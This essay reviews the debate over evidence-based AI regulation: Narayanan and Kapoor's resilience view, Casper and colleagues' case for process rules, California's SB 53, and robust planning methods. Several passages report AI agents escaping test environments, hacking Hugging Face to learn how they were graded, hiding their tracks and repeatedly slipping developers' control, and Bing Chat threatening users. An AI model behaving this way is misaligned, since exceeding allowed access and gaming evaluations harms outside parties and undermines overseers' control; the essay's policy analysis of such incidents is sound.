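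More recently, Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agreed that little empirical evidence supports estimates of catastrophe. He concluded, more mildly, that analysts have other tools for describing uncertainty and need not ask experts for a probability.

### Resilience, and how close it comes to robust planning

Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose building resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by Columbia University's Knight Institute in April 2025, they call for early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, reporting of harmful incidents, more technical expertise in government and stronger defences against attacks. They oppose "nonproliferation" policies, such as requiring licences to build powerful AI or banning open-weight models. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce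 once the knowledge has spread, and that they concentrate AI in a few companies whose failures would then affect everyone.

Much of this resembles robust planning. Narayanan and Kapoor expect experts to go on disagreeing, decline to average over guessed probabilities, and want policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their own assumptions prove wrong. They describe most of their measures as "no regret" policies. Robust planners define "regret" more strictly, as how much worse the chosen rule does in a given future than the best available rule would have done. Better hospital security is a no-regret policy in the everyday sense because it helps in almost any future. But in a future where only a licence would have stopped a disaster, relying on hospital security alone would leave enormous regret in the stricter sense.

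Aryeh Englander, a reader of the 2024 essay, made the related objection that if nobody knows how large the risk is, policies should work well whether it is high or negligible, and that uncertainty alone does not favour leaving AI unrestricted. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, admitting that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would still pursue those proposals, but cautiously and while preparing to change course. A robust planner would first want to know how bad the result could be if they changed course too late.

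Narayanan and Kapoor returned to licences and similar limits in May 2026, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. The MONITOR Act would probably have the first two if the feared harm is criminal misuse of a model, but not the third, since Congress would have to pass it. They also doubt that restrictions would gain much time, because open models were by then only months behind the best closed ones. They consider voluntary testing before release a mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare.

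### Does missing evidence favour the existing rules?

The argument is weakest when its supporters use a lack of evidence as a reason to keep the law as it is. Most of the law on fraud, negligence and computer crime predates frontier AI, and nobody has shown that it will contain the harms such models could cause. It seems odd to require evidence that new rules work without requiring the same for existing ones.

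A lack of evidence also means little when few people have looked properly. The Stanford review is often useful to opponents of regulation, but most of the studies it examined could not have established whether marginal risk was low or high. Transformer pointed out that, for the worst harms, everyone hopes direct evidence will never arrive. The newsletter also cautioned that legislation might take another 24 months after a warning, a long delay at the pace of AI progress METR has measured.

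Advocates of evidence-based policy have a reasonable answer to the first complaint. Someone has to carry the burden of proof, and if an imagined disaster were enough to shift it, governments could restrict almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared criminals would use it, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The presumption in favour of freedom is a political principle, and advocates can hold it without believing that the risk is small.

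The Science group answers the complaint about timing by accepting warnings as evidence. Laboratory tests and minor incidents can trigger a response well before a catastrophe if the tests detect what matters and legislators have prepared the response. Casado's version includes no such preparation and leaves the existing regime in place until the marginal risks are understood, however long that takes. But the Science group's version also depends on governments taking steps they have mostly put off. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in May that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, even though people on both sides support these measures.

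### What changed after the incidents of 2026

The clearest revision has come from Narayanan and Kapoor themselves. During an evaluation in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in September by listing their mistakes in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

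They now want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and favour standards for how those companies govern themselves. This fits their earlier principles better than it might seem. They had objected to restrictions on developers partly because these burdened toolmakers instead of the criminals who misused the tools. That objection no longer applies when a company's own agent breaks into another company.

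Their views on cybersecurity have changed more. In 2025 they thought that automated detection of software flaws tended to help defenders more than attackers, and that restricting it would backfire unless that balance changed. They now consider it plausible that AI agents will change it. They are not certain, but they think the evidence is already strong enough to justify urgent action.

Supporters of evidence-based rules still believe that danger will grow gradually enough for people to notice it. They think the hacking incidents support this, since the AI agents were bad at hiding their tracks, did relatively little damage and provoked a fierce public reaction. The evidence-based approach needs this belief to be true, because a government that acts on warnings must receive them before the disaster. There have now been several warnings of hacking, but a biological attack might come without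 any if the first group to succeed with an AI's help had left no failed attempts for anyone to find.

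## The case for rules that produce evidence

A government can act on a warning only if somebody passes it on, and the people who see the first signs of danger usually work for AI companies. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (February 2025), the computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell base their case for early regulation on this problem. They agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that the evidence on AI systematically misses some kinds of harm and that waiting will not fix this. They think a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing certain models, but is a reason to pass process rules immediately, because these make developers look for dangers and write down what they find.

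### What the existing evidence leaves out

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on it, so outside researchers could not learn which technical and management decisions had caused it.

A dispute over much more serious behaviour reached court in 2026. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected.

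A developer's silence gives officials little reassurance if the developer can withhold bad results. Suppose officials see a 50 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and the developer's tests would detect that ability 80 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the developer must publish every result, officials who hear of no problem can lower their estimate to about 17 percent. If it publishes only a quarter of its bad results, they can lower their estimate only to about 44 percent.

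Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model not to insult a minority group and check that it has stopped, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained this way still showed subtler biases in the words and ideas they associated with different groups. For unprecedented harms, there is no past record to examine. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986, and those successes encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings.

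The last group of biases concerns who does the research. AI researchers come mostly from a few countries and may overlook problems that matter elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India. Many also depend on the industry they study. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of several prestigious universities, which found that 88 percent of AI faculty had at some point worked for or received funding from large technology companies. It also cites a review of 100 prominent AI papers, only 2 percent of which mentioned any potential for harm.

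These biases make the evidence unreliable, but they don't prove that AI is more dangerous than it looks. Companies can also gain from exaggerating danger. Hiscott mentions the cynical theory that AI executives stress the risks to present themselves as the only people who can manage them. Benefits can also be hard to measure, as can the loss when a useful product never appears. The argument for process rules still holds, because better records would help whether the evidence makes AI look better or worse than it is.

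### Why process rules come first

Casper and colleagues compare substantive rules to bans on food ingredients, and process rules to nutrition labels. If officials ban a harmless ingredient, manufacturers have to change their recipes and customers lose products they liked, whereas requiring a pointless label only means that manufacturers have to print it.

The same reasoning answers part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that training cost is a poor guide to danger. A crude threshold could do real damage if it were used to decide which models a company may release, but if it only determines which models a company must register, a mistake usually results in some unnecessary paperwork. Casper and colleagues call that risk "practically negligible" beside the harms AI might do.

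They list 15 objectives for governments, which fall into five groups:

- **A public body:** an institute that studies risks, evaluates systems and recommends good practice.
- **Basic facts:** registration of frontier models, a description of each model's intended behaviour, and a record of the computing power used.
- **Risks and safeguards:** the developer's own risk assessment, an independent one, a plan to reduce risks, and documents on security and shutdown procedures.
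- **Events after release:** monitoring reports, incident reports and labels on AI-generated content.
- **Scrutiny:** publication of redacted documents, protection for whistleblowers, and a power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers.

Most of the list is about documents because companies have a legal reason not to write dangers down. An engineer who emails a supervisor about a design fault creates a record that an injured customer's lawyer may later show to a jury. Ford lost such a case over the Pinto in 1981, and lawyers still advise companies to be careful about what employees put in writing. If the law requires a written risk assessment that outsiders can read, a company can no longer protect itself by staying ignorant, so it has a reason to deal with the danger before anyone asks why it hasn't.

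Casper and colleagues also checked how many of the 15 objectives seven jurisdictions had met by February 2025. Counting their entries gives these totals:

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met or proposed | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

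No jurisdiction had fully met four of the objectives: independent risk assessments, records of computing power, publication of documents, and the courts' power to compare them. The last was the only one that none had met even in part. The totals give every objective equal weight, so a content label counts as much as an independent risk assessment. They were slightly too high even at the time, because Brazil's bill had passed only the Senate and Canada's had lapsed when Parliament was prorogued that January. The American row covers only federal policy. SB 53 has since introduced versions of at least five of the missing items for large developers in California, including incident reports and whistleblower protection.

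### The politics of asking for more evidence

Casper and colleagues suspect that some people who ask for more evidence mainly want delay. They print three quotations that are hard to tell apart with the subject blanked out, and invite readers to guess which one concerns AI. One is from a cancer doctor speaking to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third is from Representative Lofgren's letter about SB 1047.

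*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, shows that industries and a small group of sympathetic scientists used the same tactic in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate. They stressed whatever researchers had not yet settled and presented it as a reason to wait. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

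The analogy between the two quotations has limits. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so the doctor was asking for evidence that Congress already had. The evidence Lofgren was describing really was thin in 2024. Hiscott also points out that tobacco executives did not warn the public about cigarettes, whereas some leading figures in AI do warn about AI.

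*Pitfalls* makes a more specific charge against the academics' 2024 essay on evidence-based AI policy, which is that five of its 17 signatories had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The essay's website later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the companies. Readers should have known about these ties, which are a reason to check the essay's argument but not to reject it.

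Other scholars have criticised evidence-based policy for problems that arise even when everyone is honest. In *The Politics of Evidence* (2017), Justin Parkhurst distinguishes "technical bias", such as citing only convenient studies, from "issue bias", which arises when the use of evidence shifts a debate towards whatever researchers have measured. A debate about AI could suffer from issue bias if it considered only the marginal risk of attacks and ignored how much power a few companies were gaining. Parkhurst proposes making the institutions that select and use evidence answerable to the public.

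Paul Cairney, a political scientist, argues in *The Politics of Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2016) that more research can reduce uncertainty but cannot remove ambiguity, by which he means disagreement about what the problem is. Research can only partly settle whether an AI agent's break-in is a security lapse, a product defect or an early sign of lost control, and each answer leads to a different law.

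Andrea Saltelli and Mario Giampietro go further in *What is wrong with evidence based policy, and how can it be improved?* (2017), arguing that officials often settle on one description of a problem and then produce precise numbers within it, leaving out what other people legitimately care about. Regulators of genetically modified food, for instance, studied whether it was safe to eat, while many citizens wanted to know who needed it and who would profit. Saltelli and Giampietro recommend testing a policy under several descriptions of the problem and discarding it if it proves unworkable or unacceptable under them, much as robust planners test policies under several possible futures.

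Defenders of evidence-based policy can accept nearly all of this and reply that misusing a standard does not refute it. Tobacco companies eventually lost the argument because the evidence against smoking was overwhelming. They could delay for so long partly because nobody had made them say in advance what evidence they would accept. It is fair to ask anyone who now wants more evidence about AI to say in advance what evidence they would accept.

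### "Trust but verify" in California

The two camps came closer together in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. Five of its authors had signed the essay that Casper and colleagues criticised, yet the design they helped produce closely resembles the process rules Casper and colleagues wanted. The report also uses a broad definition of evidence that includes history, modelling and simulations as well as observed harm.

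The report's motto was "trust but verify". Because AI companies have most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies check the companies' claims using outside evaluations, incident reports and information from whistleblowers. For example, if a company says its model cannot help a novice make a weapon, officials should be able to see how the company tested this and compare the result with what happens after release.

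Senator Scott Wiener added much of this approach to SB 53 in July 2025, as *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes. After Newsom signed the bill, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) called it a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures" in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. Whether the law generates evidence is a useful test of it, since it could fail to do so even if every company obeyed it.

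### What SB 53 produced in its first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In February, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to judge how such laws would change companies' practices or reduce harm. By November, Singer and colleagues were calling SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last. They wanted better ways to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate its own development.

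The most visible failure was in incident reporting. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, California said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch 2026) concludes that the same attack was reportable in Europe, though similar ones in future may not be. Californians learned about the most important incident of the law's first year mainly because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

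Newsom responded in September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which justified a review by citing recent hacking by AI agents and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. He asked officials to consider widening the definition of a reportable incident, having independent bodies verify companies' safety frameworks, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

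The safety frameworks themselves are a mixed source of evidence. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) followed 710 commitments through 12 revisions of developers' frameworks. A reader relying on the company's own account of a revision could not properly identify 64 percent of the changes that mattered. The figure falls to 30 percent if a company gets credit for mentioning the general area of a change. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to leave those unannounced than changes that strengthened one.

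SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, but not to list each change. A company could truthfully write that it had updated its tests "in light of experience" without mentioning that it had dropped one. Zhu proposes requiring a list, which would take very little effort. His percentages warrant some caution because an AI model did the first round of coding and other AI runs did the reliability checks, with no second human coder. They also describe revisions since 2024, so they show a gap in the law but do not measure its effect.

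Two other parts of the system remain weak or unfinished. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects. Newsom's order gives officials until May 2027 to publish the criteria for independent verification organisations, which a separate law created in September 2026. The "trust but verify" system will therefore rely much more on trust than on verification for at least its first 16 months.

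Outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The state will begin publishing anonymised summaries in 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. CalMatters (2025) provides a rough baseline for later comparison. It reported that only three of 13 companies in a Stanford group's study regularly published incident reports, and that companies' average transparency score had fallen over the previous year. Even if those figures improve, researchers will struggle to tell how much SB 53 contributed, because Europe's rules began at about the same time and cover many of the same companies.

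### The cost of process rules

Writing and publishing documents probably costs the largest companies little. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight developers. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says these companies are "basically already doing these things". Their main worry was how to comply without revealing trade secrets.

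The burden of compliance depends heavily on a company's size, however. Suppose compliance takes 20 employees who each cost $400,000 a year, or $8 million in total. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.04 percent of its revenue on compliance. A company just over SB 53's $500 million line would spend 1.6 percent, and a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 40 percent if the law applied to it. Process rules stay cheap partly because legislators exempt smaller companies. Costs also grow if each state requires different documents, which is one reason CSIS expects a single federal framework to reduce the burden.

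Some items on the list of 15 are also more burdensome than others. Registering a model means filling out a form, but an independent risk assessment requires skilled people, access to the model and perhaps a delay before release. Casper and colleagues reply that major developers had already promised to carry out the most burdensome measures, such as risk assessments. That is a fair answer for those developers, but it also means that part of the benefit must come from holding them to promises they would otherwise break, and keeping those promises can be expensive.

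OpenAI gave some idea of the expense in August 2026. The company had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked California to go beyond reporting and require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its own improvements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller competitors might be unable to absorb such costs, so such a rule could also protect OpenAI's lead.

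OpenAI's burden came from changing how it worked, not from reporting. But Casper and colleagues want documents to change how companies work. A process rule is likely to impose a negligible burden only where it changes very little. If a reporting duty leads a developer to discover a danger and spend six months fixing it, those six months are part of the rule's burden, though the work may be well worth doing.

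### Paperwork

Other critics think SB 53 changes too little. According to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), the law "merely provides disclosure of intent", although catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. Before SB 53 passed, an analysis for the California State Assembly acknowledged that the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose.

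There is good evidence that voluntary frameworks were vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework scored 34 percent and the median was 18 percent. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it nearly impossible to show that they broke a commitment.

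The scores also support a reply to the critics, since Stelling and colleagues could expose the weak commitments only because companies had published them. They also found that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so a regulator could demand much more without asking for anything new. The documents are useful if someone competent reads them and can act on what they find, so independent audits, like those Illinois will require, matter more than the documents' length.

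### Overreach

Some opponents of regulation accept that a reporting duty is harmless in itself but expect it to lead to much heavier rules. Casper and colleagues agree that this can happen, but reply that legislators would still have to pass those rules, and would do so because the reported information persuaded them. It would be strange to deny a democracy information about the products its citizens use to prevent this.

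California provides an early test. Free-market supporters had praised SB 53 for its restraint. The Reason Foundation liked that it relied on disclosure and incident reports instead of approval before release, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a fast-changing technology. Less than 14 months after signing the law, Governor Newsom released recommendations that went far beyond it. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), his office proposed mandatory state safety standards, independent testing throughout development, and powers to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and to cap AI systems' work on designing their successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations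 Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Opponents can say they predicted this, and supporters can say the state learned something and responded. The incidents strongly support better containment and wider incident reporting, because models escaped from test environments. The cap on self-improvement rests much more on a forecast, because none of the reported incidents involved an AI designing its successor without human help. Legislators could consistently accept the first two proposals and reject the cap.

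Casper and colleagues don't address a subtler form of the objection. Most of their 15 objectives collect information about danger. Only the monitoring reports, which would cover a model's uses and impacts, seem likely to record much about benefits, and none of the objectives measures the drawbacks of the rules themselves. A legislature that received a hundred incident reports a year and no reports of delayed medicines would tend to tighten its rules, even if the delays did more harm. Effects that are easy to measure would again get more weight than the rest. Governments could reduce the problem by requiring agencies to publish how long their reviews take and which releases they delay.

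### How much evidence would be enough?

If the reporting system worked perfectly, a regulator would learn how many times developers lost control of an agent, how many test runs they had done, and what damage followed. That would be much more informative than the figure of 80 incidents at OpenAI alone, which could be alarming or reassuring depending on whether it came from a thousand test runs or a hundred million.

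The regulator would still have to decide what to do. If one run in a million ended in a break-in, that rate might justify a containment standard, an approval requirement like the MONITOR Act's, or no new rule. Casper and colleagues say that substantive rules need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that officials can change over time, but they do not say how much evidence should lead to which rule. Governments could settle some of this beforehand with if-then triggers, but someone would still have to choose the trigger levels.

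More incident reports would not remove the difficulty, because they provide more evidence about the harm than about the remedy. Even if an approval system had worked for aircraft, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's work on evidence suggests that regulators should check whether the conditions that made it work exist in AI. And if the worst harms come without warning, the regulator will have to choose a rule before there is evidence of how well it prevents them.

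## The case for plans that hold across many futures

A regulator who has to choose a rule before that evidence exists can work out the conditions under which each candidate would fail, rather than forecast how AI will develop, and then look for a rule that fails under few conditions. This is the central idea of robust planning. A plan is robust if it performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, where a future is one complete set of assumptions about how the world turns out.

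Policy analysts often combine the evidence into a forecast and recommend whatever works best if the forecast is right. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) accepts that this works well when forecasts are accurate and uncontroversial. It argues that when forecasts are contested, people either fight over them and decide nothing, or trust one and adopt a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. A law built around today's training methods would fail in the second way if developers found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

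Congress faced a contested forecast in 2007, when it debated whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers had stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and the government had promised to help pay for very large losses if they offered cover again. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack.

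RAND researchers could not predict what share of uninsured losses from a terrorist attack a future Congress would cover, so they varied it from 0 to 100 percent. They ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities and found that two mattered most: that share and the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice the losses from the 2001 attacks. The federal guarantee for terrorism insurance saved taxpayers money under a very wide range of assumptions. Anyone who opposed it because of its cost now had to argue that Congress would give uninsured owners almost nothing. Congress renewed the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues, who are not neutral, think the analysis contributed significantly to the debate.

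People can also agree on a plan without agreeing on a forecast. Suppose one legislator thinks an AI-assisted biological attack is likely within a decade, and another thinks it is fantasy. Both might support the tighter checks on suppliers of biological materials that the Science group recommended. They would find it harder to agree on an approval system for frontier models, because if it delays useful products, the sceptic loses something in every future she considers realistic. Analysts could show the legislators which assumption divides them, but that might not produce a compromise. The legislators would also have to agree on what counts as acceptable performance, which depends on their values as well as the facts.

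Robust planners still use evidence. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, wants decision-makers to manage uncertainty through the actions they choose rather than wait for science to remove it all. Knowing where a plan fails also helps researchers decide what to study. In the insurance debate, a better idea of what Congress would do after an attack would have mattered much more than better estimates of most of the 17 quantities.

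### Exploring with models instead of predicting

RAND's insurance model was useful even though nobody could check whether it was right. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, explained how this is possible. Engineers can test a model of a bridge against measurements of real bridges and then use it to predict how a new one will behave, but nobody can test a model of a future war this way, and adding detail does not help.

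Bankes imagines generals who commission a combat simulation that includes everything. It grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so the staff can run only a few cases and struggle to explain the results. The project eventually collapses, and work begins on its successor.

Large models can also be biased, because modellers represent in detail whatever they know how to model and leave out the rest. A detailed model of an AI law might estimate the cost of compliance staff to the nearest thousand dollars and omit the chance that a hidden ability leads to an attack.

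Bankes's alternative is exploratory modelling. Analysts run many fairly simple models under many assumptions, treating each run as an experiment to see what would follow if those assumptions were true. A set of runs can support an argument, even though no single run is a forecast. For example, analysts might resolve every uncertainty in a rival plan's favour and find that their own plan still does better. They might also find one plausible case in which a popular plan fails disastrously, which is enough to refute a claim that the plan is safe. Bankes considers the argument the main result of such a study and holds that the model's outputs mean nothing for policy without it.

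He developed the distinction in the 1993 journal article *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, and researchers still use it. Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, illustrates it with a simulation by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which people with a mild preference for neighbours like themselves end up in a segregated city. Schelling used the simulation to show that segregation can arise without strong prejudice, not to predict the future of any real city.

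Chen worries that analysts are losing this habit now that they can fill simulations with people played by language models. Users who get a fluent answer tend to judge whether it is believable, though they would learn more by varying the conditions and comparing the results. Language models also tend to give likely responses, so they are a poor source of surprising futures unless users press for unlikely ones. An agency that used such a simulation to test an AI law could easily mistake one plausible story for a forecast.

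### Robust Decision Making, step by step

Robust Decision Making is the best-known method built on exploratory modelling. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes it as combining exploratory modelling, decision analysis, scenarios and a technique for finding the assumptions on which a plan depends. Analysts and decision-makers work through its five steps, usually more than once.

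They begin by framing the decision under four headings. For a rule on approving frontier models, these might contain:

- Uncertainties that officials cannot settle in time, such as how fast capabilities will grow, how often tests miss a dangerous ability, and whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.
- Policy levers, meaning the options open to the government, such as a reporting duty, independent audits, an approval requirement or some mixture of these.
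- Relationships between the levers, the uncertainties and the results. For instance, blocking a dangerous model prevents less harm if criminals can download a similar one.
- Measures of success, such as lives saved, money spent and the length of time for which useful products are delayed.

The analysts then test each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, sampled from across the whole range of each uncertainty, and record how every plan performs in every sampled future. They use a sample because they cannot try every combination. Six uncertainties with ten possible values each give a million. At this stage the analysts do not need to say how likely any future is, although critics reply that the choice of ranges can introduce unstated assumptions about probability.

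The most distinctive step is scenario discovery, in which analysts look for a short description of the futures in which a plan fails. They often use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. This algorithm treats each future as a point inside a box with one dimension for each uncertainty. It cuts a thin slice, typically about 5 percent of the points, off one face of the box, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining points. It repeats this on each smaller box. Eventually the box contains mostly failures, and analysts can translate its edges into conditions such as "capabilities double in under five months, and tests miss more than a third of dangerous models".

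Two measures help analysts decide which box to use:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

Suppose a plan fails in 300 of 1,000 futures, and a box holds 250 futures, 225 of them failures. The box has a coverage of 75 percent, because it contains 225 of the 300 failures, and a density of 90 percent, because 225 of its 250 futures are failures. Narrowing the box might leave 100 futures, 99 of them failures, which would raise density to 99 percent but lower coverage to 33 percent. Analysts also prefer boxes with only two or three conditions, because a committee would struggle to discuss a scenario with nine. Density describes only the sampled futures, so a density of 90 percent does not mean that the plan has a 90 percent chance of failing.

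This simplification has drawbacks, which Helgeson illustrates with a stylised example about Boston's reservoirs. If the city wants at least a 95 percent chance of meeting demand in any year, planners can divide all possible climates into "too dry" and "wet enough". Climate scientists then have much less to estimate, but "too dry" includes both mild and severe shortages. The dividing line also depends on the existing reservoirs, so it may be of little use for judging a different plan.

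Once planners know where a plan fails, they revise it and test the new version against the same futures. Lempert and colleagues describe a Southern California water agency whose 25-year plan failed in 120 of 200 futures, meaning it cost at least 20 percent more than the agency's best estimate. The failures occurred when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10 percent, the share soaking into the ground also fell, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The agency considered keeping the same early investments but checking every five years whether supply was falling too far behind demand, and acting if it was. That change alone reduced the failures to about 30.

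The last step is to show decision-makers the trade-offs. In the water study, adopting every proposed improvement immediately would have removed almost all the failures, but it was the hardest option to carry out. The agency used judgment rather than a formula to choose regular checks plus early work on recycling and storage, which left 25 failures. Lempert thinks experts should develop such plans together with the public and decision-makers, partly because wrong predictions can damage trust in expertise.

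### Regret, satisficing and info-gap robustness

The word "acceptably" in the definition of a robust plan can mean several things, and the choice of measure can change which plan looks best. An invented seaside town with an old sea wall could raise the wall for £20 million or build a storm barrier for £90 million. The table shows each plan's value in millions of pounds (the flood damage it prevents minus its cost) for different amounts of sea level rise.

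| Plan | 20 cm | 40 cm | 60 cm | 120 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the wall alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise the wall | 10 | 40 | 80 | −20 |
| Build the barrier | −60 | −30 | 10 | 210 |

At 120 cm the sea pours over the raised wall, so the town has spent its £20 million for nothing.

Regret, the chosen plan's shortfall from the best available plan in a given future, can be written in symbols, where V(s, f) is the value of plan s in future f:

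regret(s, f) = max V(s′, f) − V(s, f), taking the maximum over all available plans s′

If the sea rises by 20 cm, the barrier's regret is 10 − (−60), or £70 million. It is also £70 million at 40 and 60 cm, and zero at 120 cm. The raised wall's regret is zero in the first three futures but £230 million in the last. Minimax regret, the rule of picking the option whose largest regret is smallest, therefore favours the barrier.

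Satisficing means picking the option that meets a set standard in the most futures:

satisficing score(s) = number of futures in which V(s, f) meets the standard ÷ number of all futures

If the town wants a plan worth at least £10 million, raising the wall succeeds in three futures out of four and the barrier in two, so the town should raise the wall. If it wants at least £100 million, the barrier succeeds in one future and raising the wall in none. The score also doesn't measure the size of a failure, so a plan that misses the standard by £1 million counts as no better than one that bankrupts the town.

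Info-gap theory, developed by the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, begins with a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate can be before the plan stops meeting its standard:

robustness(s) = the largest α such that V(s, u) meets the standard for every u within α of the best estimate

Here u is the true value of the uncertain quantity. Suppose the town's best estimate is a rise of 40 cm, and the raised wall is worth at least £10 million for any rise between 20 and 80 cm. The wall still meets the standard if the estimate is wrong by up to 20 cm in either direction, so its robustness is 20 cm. The barrier misses the standard at 40 cm, so its robustness is zero.

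The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that this tests plans only near the best estimate. When uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be little better than a guess, and the true value may be far from it. If the sea could rise by as much as 200 cm, and the barrier meets the standard from 60 cm upwards, then the barrier works over 140 cm of that range and the wall over only 60 cm. Info-gap theory still ranks the wall first. A defender could reply that planners should use the method only when they have some reason to trust the estimate, but that would limit it to problems where uncertainty is less severe. The objection is serious for AI because experts' estimates of catastrophic risk differ so much that none is an obvious place to start.

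### Plans that change as the future unfolds

The town could raise the wall now and build the barrier later if the sea keeps rising. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for designing plans like this. It lists Collingridge, who advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, among the method's forerunners.

Planners first look for each measure's tipping point, the condition under which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. In the town, the raised wall might stop meeting the safety standard once the sea has risen by 80 cm. That would take 80 years if the sea rises 1 cm a year, but only 40 years at 2 cm a year. Planners can therefore know fairly well how much sea-level rise would make the wall inadequate without knowing when it will happen. Haasnoot and colleagues think the timing needs to be only roughly right, for example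 "at earliest within 40 years, and at latest within 60 years".

A pathway is a sequence of measures in which a new one takes over when the previous one reaches its tipping point. Haasnoot and colleagues draw the pathways like a metro map, where terminal stations mark tipping points and transfer stations mark where planners can switch to another measure. The town could raise the wall and then build the barrier, or raise the wall and later move the lowest streets inland. The map also helps planners notice early decisions that would close a route. If the council allows houses on the only suitable site for a barrier, the town can no longer take the first route.

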